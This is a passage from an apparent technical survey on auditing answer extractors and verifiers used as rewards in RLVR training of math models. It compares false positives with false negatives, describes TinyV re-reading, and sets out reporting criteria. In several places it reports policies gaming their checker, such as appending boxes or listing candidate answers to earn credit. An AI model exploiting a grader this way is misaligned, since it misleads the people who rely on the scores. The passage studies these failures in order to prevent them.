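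An answer extractor can misread one output and read the next correctly, which scrambles the comparisons within a group. Plesner and colleagues tested this by reversing the verdicts on 10 per cent of individual outputs. The best score during training was 86.4, compared with 89.1 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate and 90.0 with no errors. J was 0.8 in both corrupted cases. The 86.4 comes from only two runs, but the scrambled comparisons give some reason to expect a difference. The researchers also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, which they say doesn't represent a checker that makes the same errors every time.

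Some of the improvement may also have come from formatting. Training penalised any output without a properly marked code block, and the researchers kept this penalty when they reversed the test results. The policy could therefore learn to format its code correctly even from groups with misleading test results.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* disputes the claim that more computing power can make up for a poor checker. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with random errors added to the rewards. The loss of accuracy persisted even when they greatly increased the number of outputs per question. This result is important in practice, but it tests the theory only indirectly, because Rad and colleagues predict that more training steps will close the gap, and extra outputs per question mainly make each step less noisy.

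A rise in test scores after training doesn't prove that the reward is sound either. *Checking the Checkers* discusses an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a well-known mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that limiting the size of each update favours behaviours the model already has, and another is that the model had seen the test problems before.

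### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

The studies of random errors disagree about whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful at equal J. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, at a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found instead that accuracy fell faster as false negatives increased than as false positives did.

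Question difficulty could explain both results. A policy that scores about 20 per cent even with a perfect checker is working mostly on hard questions, where false positives weaken the normalised signal more. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and once a policy solves most of them, false negatives do more damage. Neither result confirms this, but repeating either experiment on easy and hard questions separately could test it.

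*Checking the Checkers* cites Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to put precision first. The current version of their paper doesn't recommend this and states that its experiments don't establish a general preference. They varied the two error rates separately, but with their method, swapping the rates leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged. If a run with many false positives and few false negatives performs differently from a run with the rates reversed, the difference therefore can't show which error is worse.

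Plesner and colleagues also trained policies with language models as judges. The smaller judge had a recall above 0.90 but lower precision than the larger one. Its policy reached a best score of 70.4, compared with 87.1 for the policy trained with the larger judge. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while its policy's true score fell. They do not attribute these results to precision alone, because each judge scored outputs from a different policy, and measured precision depends on the policy as well as the judge.

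*Checking the Checkers* reconciles most of the conflicting results by distinguishing errors that a policy can learn to trigger from those it can't. Random errors mainly slow training, though they can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. False positives that a policy can produce at will can stop or reverse its progress, even if they are rare at first. Errors that depend on the question but that the policy can't trigger tend to lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

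On this view, what the checker's errors have in common matters more than how many there are. In the worked example, the checker credited five wrong outputs. If each one contains a stray number that happened to match the reference answer, the policy has little to learn from them. If all five end in a list of possible answers, training is likely to produce many more like them, and this could not be predicted from a precision of 0.99 before training.

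## Repairing an extractor and deciding whether to use it

A programmer can usually tell what to repair after reading a few hundred rejected outputs. The easiest repair is to change how the program normalises answers. Adding fallback patterns takes a little more work, but both changes can be tested on stored outputs. Asking the model for a fixed format requires the team to generate the outputs again. The last option is to have a language model re-read the rejected outputs, which adds a second program that needs its own audit. Any of these repairs can raise recall, but most can also make the checker mark wrong answers as correct.

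### Better normalisation

*TinyV* sorts correct answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, into seven classes with 31 subcategories. The most common cause of rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, such as "odd" compared with "Any odd number of participants". Formatting differences came second, and notation differences, such as an interval compared with an inequality, came third. Many of the formatting cases need only one line of code each, such as a line that deletes the degree sign from 18.8° or the "N=" from "N=n".

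Other pairs on the list, such as P(x) and p(x), 1.27% and 1.3%, and the same solutions in a different order, are equivalent only in context. A program that always ignored case, rounding and order would confuse two variables, accept an answer less precise than the question requires, and take the point (6, 3) for (3, 6). Xin's reference cascade made the same kind of error when its tolerance let it accept 10,001 for 10,000. Tying each rule to a type of answer is safer, because the program can then ignore order in a set of solutions but not in a pair of coordinates.

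After any change to the extractor, the programmer should rescore all the stored outputs so that early and late ones are scored by the same rules. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) extended its parser during the main run to read ratios and grouped integers. It kept the existing outputs and later rescored all 804 with the same parser, which changed no verdicts.

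They also checked notation, and the program accepted 247 of 248 inputs. But 201 of these were reference answers compared with themselves. It accepted 46 of the 47 rewritten forms, which is the useful result. Testing equivalent forms can't show whether a new rule credits wrong answers. To check this, the programmer needs answers known to be wrong, like the meaning-changing rewrites in Xin's audit.

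### A fallback rule, worked through

Suppose the programmer adds a fallback pattern to the checker from the worked example. It recovers 60 of the 120 correct outputs that the checker missed, but also marks another 20 incorrect outputs as correct.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs credited | 480 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Incorrect outputs credited | 5 of 400 | 25 of 400 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.90 |
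| False-positive rate | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| J | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Measured accuracy | 48.5% | 56.5% |

The measured accuracy is now 3.5 points below the true 60 per cent, down from 11.5 points below. Two of the eight points gained come from wrong answers scored as correct, so part of the improvement is two kinds of error cancelling out.

The same fallback would make a weak model's score less accurate. If the error rates stay the same, a model that gets 10 per cent of the questions right would score 9.1 per cent before the repair and 14.6 per cent after it. The repair brings the score closer to the true value only for models that get more than 20 per cent right.

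Whether a repair of this kind raises J depends on how good the checker already is. Let R and f be the checker's recall and false-positive rate, r the share of the missed correct outputs that the repair recovers, and s the share of the rightly rejected outputs that it credits. Then

change in J = r(1 − R) − s(1 − f).

Here r is 60/120 and s is 20/395, so J rises by 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. A fallback that recovers half the missed answers can credit up to about 10 per cent of the rejected wrong answers before J falls. If recall were already 0.95, the limit would be about 2.5 per cent.

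As a reward, the repaired checker gives a slightly stronger average signal, but its false-positive rate is five times as high. The risk depends on whether the 20 newly credited outputs share a pattern that the policy could learn to produce, such as a list of candidate values at the end. Someone should read all 20 before using the fallback in training. If they share a pattern, the programmer can keep the fallback for benchmark scores and leave it out of the reward.

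### Asking for a format

Prompting the model to put its answer in a box or between tags makes extraction easier without loosening the rules. Unlike adding a fallback, it doesn't create a new way for a wrong answer to be credited. It can change the answers, though, because a strict format may constrain the model's reasoning, as Molfese and colleagues suspected. Scores from the new prompt are also not comparable with those from the old one.

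Some models follow such instructions less reliably than others. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, a documentation page for a benchmark of measurements on medical images, gives rejection rates for a parser that reads only the text between two answer tags. The parser rejected 23.0 per cent of the responses about tumour and lesion size from 18 models, but 85 per cent of those from Llama-3.2-11B. Compliance with a format request therefore needs to be checked separately for each model.

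Training can also produce format gain. *Checking the Checkers* cites policies that learned to append a box in order to pass Math-Verify.

### Re-reading every rejected output

*TinyV* also introduces a small language model of the same name, trained to catch the rule-based checker's mistakes. It has 1.5 billion parameters and takes the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked as input. Like the second stage of the hybrid checker by Huang and colleagues, it runs only after the rule-based checker, in this case Prime Verifier, has rejected an output. This saves time, but the small model can only overturn rejections, so both recall and the false-positive rate can only stay the same or rise.

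Of the rejected outputs, 38.5 per cent proved correct, but this is not a false-negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs that were rejected. The results for each question's group of outputs are more relevant to training. Early in one run, Prime Verifier rejected all eight attempts at about half the questions. According to language-model labels, all eight were wrong for only 35 per cent of questions. For the roughly 15 per cent that make up the difference, the policy had produced at least one correct output but learned nothing from it.

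The researchers then trained two policies with GRPO, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. These are the final scores, in per cent:

| Starting model | Test | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three other tests | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of three other tests | 55.3 | 56.9 |

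Across all four tests, the averages rose from 51.8 to 54.5 and from 57.2 to 60.0. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, 250 questions that the researchers chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. They also trained on questions that had produced false negatives. The experiment shows that re-reading helps where the rules fail often, but it is weak evidence of a benefit on ordinary mathematics. However, the other three tests may understate the gain, because Prime Verifier graded them and could have rejected correct answers in formats that TinyV had rewarded.

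TinyV added only 6 per cent to the training time. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict performed about as well, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. *Checking the Checkers* points out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. The survey also reports that an accurate checker may add little. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

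### Estimating missed answers during training

Cai, Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, re-read only a sample of the rejections and use the result to adjust the update. By default, TinyV re-reads a random tenth of the outputs that the rules reject. If it overturns n of them, the estimated number of missed correct outputs is 10n, and

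false-negative rate = 10n / (10n + outputs credited by the rules).

In the worked example, TinyV would re-read about 52 of the 515 rejected outputs. A perfect re-reader would overturn 12 of them, which scales to about 120 of all the rejected outputs. The estimated recall loss is then 120/(120 + 485), or 0.20, which matches the checker's true recall loss. The formula treats every output the rules credited as correct, which is a reasonable approximation when precision is 0.99.

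The correction then gives each output a fixed weight in the update, depending on whether it was credited. With a false-negative rate of 0.20, a credited output gets +0.20 and a rejected one gets −0.80. A correct output has an 80 per cent chance of credit, so its average weight is 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0. An incorrect output has an average weight of −0.79, which is −J. On average, the update therefore leaves correct outputs alone and makes incorrect ones less probable.

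Cai and colleagues compared this method with the plain rule-based reward on six mathematics benchmarks. The scores are average accuracies on a single attempt.

| Starting model | Rules only | Rules and re-reading | Re-reading and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
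| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When a question counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right, two of the four models did better than with the rules alone and two did slightly worse.

Re-reading without the correction lowered the score of three models, and false positives are one likely reason. On 500 MATH outputs, the rules rejected 52 correct answers and credited no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 81 correct answers and credited 168 wrong ones. Re-reading only a random sample can also give identical correct answers in the same group different rewards.

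False positives in re-reading also inflate the estimated false-negative rate. In the corrected run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV re-read 9.3 per cent of all outputs and overturned 27 per cent of those rejections. If those were a tenth of all rejections, the rules rejected 93 per cent of the outputs, and the formula gives a false-negative rate of nearly 80 per cent. That is hard to believe, since Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers missed only 6 to 14 per cent of correct answers on the same dataset, though with a different model.

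The method's gain may come largely from replacing GRPO's group normalisation with fixed weights, rather than from an accurate estimate. With fixed weights, a group of eight rejected outputs still produces an update. The uncorrected update already has the same average direction, with a gap of J between correct and incorrect outputs, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the average update. In their test with artificial errors, the true false-negative rate was 0.2, and the results barely changed when they set the assumed rate to values between 0.1 and 0.3. Training with weights chosen without any re-reading would test this explanation.

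The method did well when Cai and colleagues made the errors depend on the answer's format, which is closer to how rules fail. The policy trained with the correction scored 31.9 on average, compared with 17.6 without it and 20.3 before training. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the correction failed when the reference answers repeated the model's mistakes, and that nobody has tested it against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

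### What to show for each use

After repairing its extractor, a team still has to decide whether it is good enough to use. The criteria below follow from the arithmetic and experiments in the earlier sections, but they are not an established standard.

| Use of the extractor | What an audit should show | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| One absolute score | The bias in measured accuracy and its interval, from labelled outputs of the same model | The bias, or the uncertainty left after a Rogan-Gladen correction, is too large for the claim |
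| A comparison of models | Recall and false-positive rate for each model | The difference in bias could account for the difference in scores |
| A study of the answers themselves | Extraction-level precision and recall, for each group compared | Misread or missing answers could produce the effect under study |
| A training reward | Recall, false-positive rate and repeated audits on the policy's own outputs | The false positives share a feature that the policy could learn to produce |

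The team could use the repaired checker to give a rough absolute score for model X in the worked example, provided that they report or correct the remaining bias of 3.5 points. They could not use it to compare X with model Y, which gets 55 per cent right and had a recall of 0.95 before the repair. If the fallback also recovers half of Y's missed answers and raises the false-positive rate to 0.0625, Y would score 56.4 per cent and X 56.5. The repair would remove Y's earlier false lead, but the scores would not show that X's true accuracy is five points higher.

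A study of the answers themselves would still need an extraction-level audit of the repaired program, because the verdict table leaves out most misreadings.

When an extractor is used as a reward, auditing it before training isn't enough, because the policy's outputs change during training. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A long run also needs checks in between, but they can be small. If a trick that fools the extractor accounts for a tenth of the credited outputs, a random sample of 30 credited outputs has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one example. The survey also recommends tracking a more trusted grader alongside the reward. When the reward rises and the trusted score doesn't, someone should read the newly credited outputs before training continues.

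### What to report

*Checking the Checkers* proposes a reporting protocol for training studies, much of which also suits benchmarks. Studies would report the checker's identity, version, extraction settings and coverage, and list the grader used for final evaluation separately. They would also report the rate of invalid responses and either the false-positive and false-negative rates or J with an interval. The two separate rates are more useful than J, which can't show whether a checker's errors raise or lower a score. For training, the protocol adds results from several seeds and model families, and comparisons with random rewards and format-only rewards. The format-only comparison would show how much of an improvement comes from learning to put answers where the checker can extract them.

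The extractor's version matters, and so do the versions of its supporting software. Xin fixed the version of the LaTeX parser because its behaviour differs between releases. The matching rules matter as much. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) states its rules for MATH. Different LaTeX commands for one half count as the same answer, but a LaTeX fraction and 0.5 do not. A response without a box counts as wrong, while a question whose reference solution has no box is excluded. The paper also acknowledges that the strict rule may mislabel equivalent answers. With these details, readers can at least tell which errors to expect.

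A report of the audit should state how the team chose the outputs, what the annotators saw, whether any of the outputs had helped to write the rules, and the counts behind each metric. For the stratified audit of the original checker, six numbers are enough: 485 credited and 515 rejected outputs, 100 labelled from each group, and 99 correct among the labelled credited outputs and 23 among the labelled rejected ones. Readers can calculate precision, recall and their intervals from these counts, but not from an F1 of 0.88 alone. Releasing the stored outputs and verdicts lets others apply a different extractor, as Lyu and Hugging Face did with theirs.

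MedVision produces two reports for each task, one from the strict parser and one that also includes answers in other formats. A language model re-reads every response without seeing the image or the correct answer. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer, and a program then finds that sentence in the response and reads the number from it. This rules out invented numbers, though the language model could still quote an intermediate result. The pipeline labels each response as having an answer in the expected format, an answer in another format, no stated answer, or an undetermined result. The last label covers failures of the pipeline itself and applies to about 0.4 per cent of responses.

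Re-reading raised the "success rate" for tumour and lesion size from 77.0 to 89.7 per cent, and for Llama-3.2-11B from 14.5 to 97.9 per cent. The strict success rates and the rejection rates add up to 100 per cent, so these figures measure coverage, the share of answers the program could read. MedVision reports the accuracy of the measurements separately.

If the strict parser found an answer, MedVision keeps it even when the language model's output differs. This protects the published figures from the language model's errors, but leaves the parser's own misreadings in both reports. The rate of disagreement gives some indication of how common these misreadings are. Rerunning the language model can produce different results even on identical hardware, so MedVision treats the model's saved outputs as the official record and advises users to publish them.
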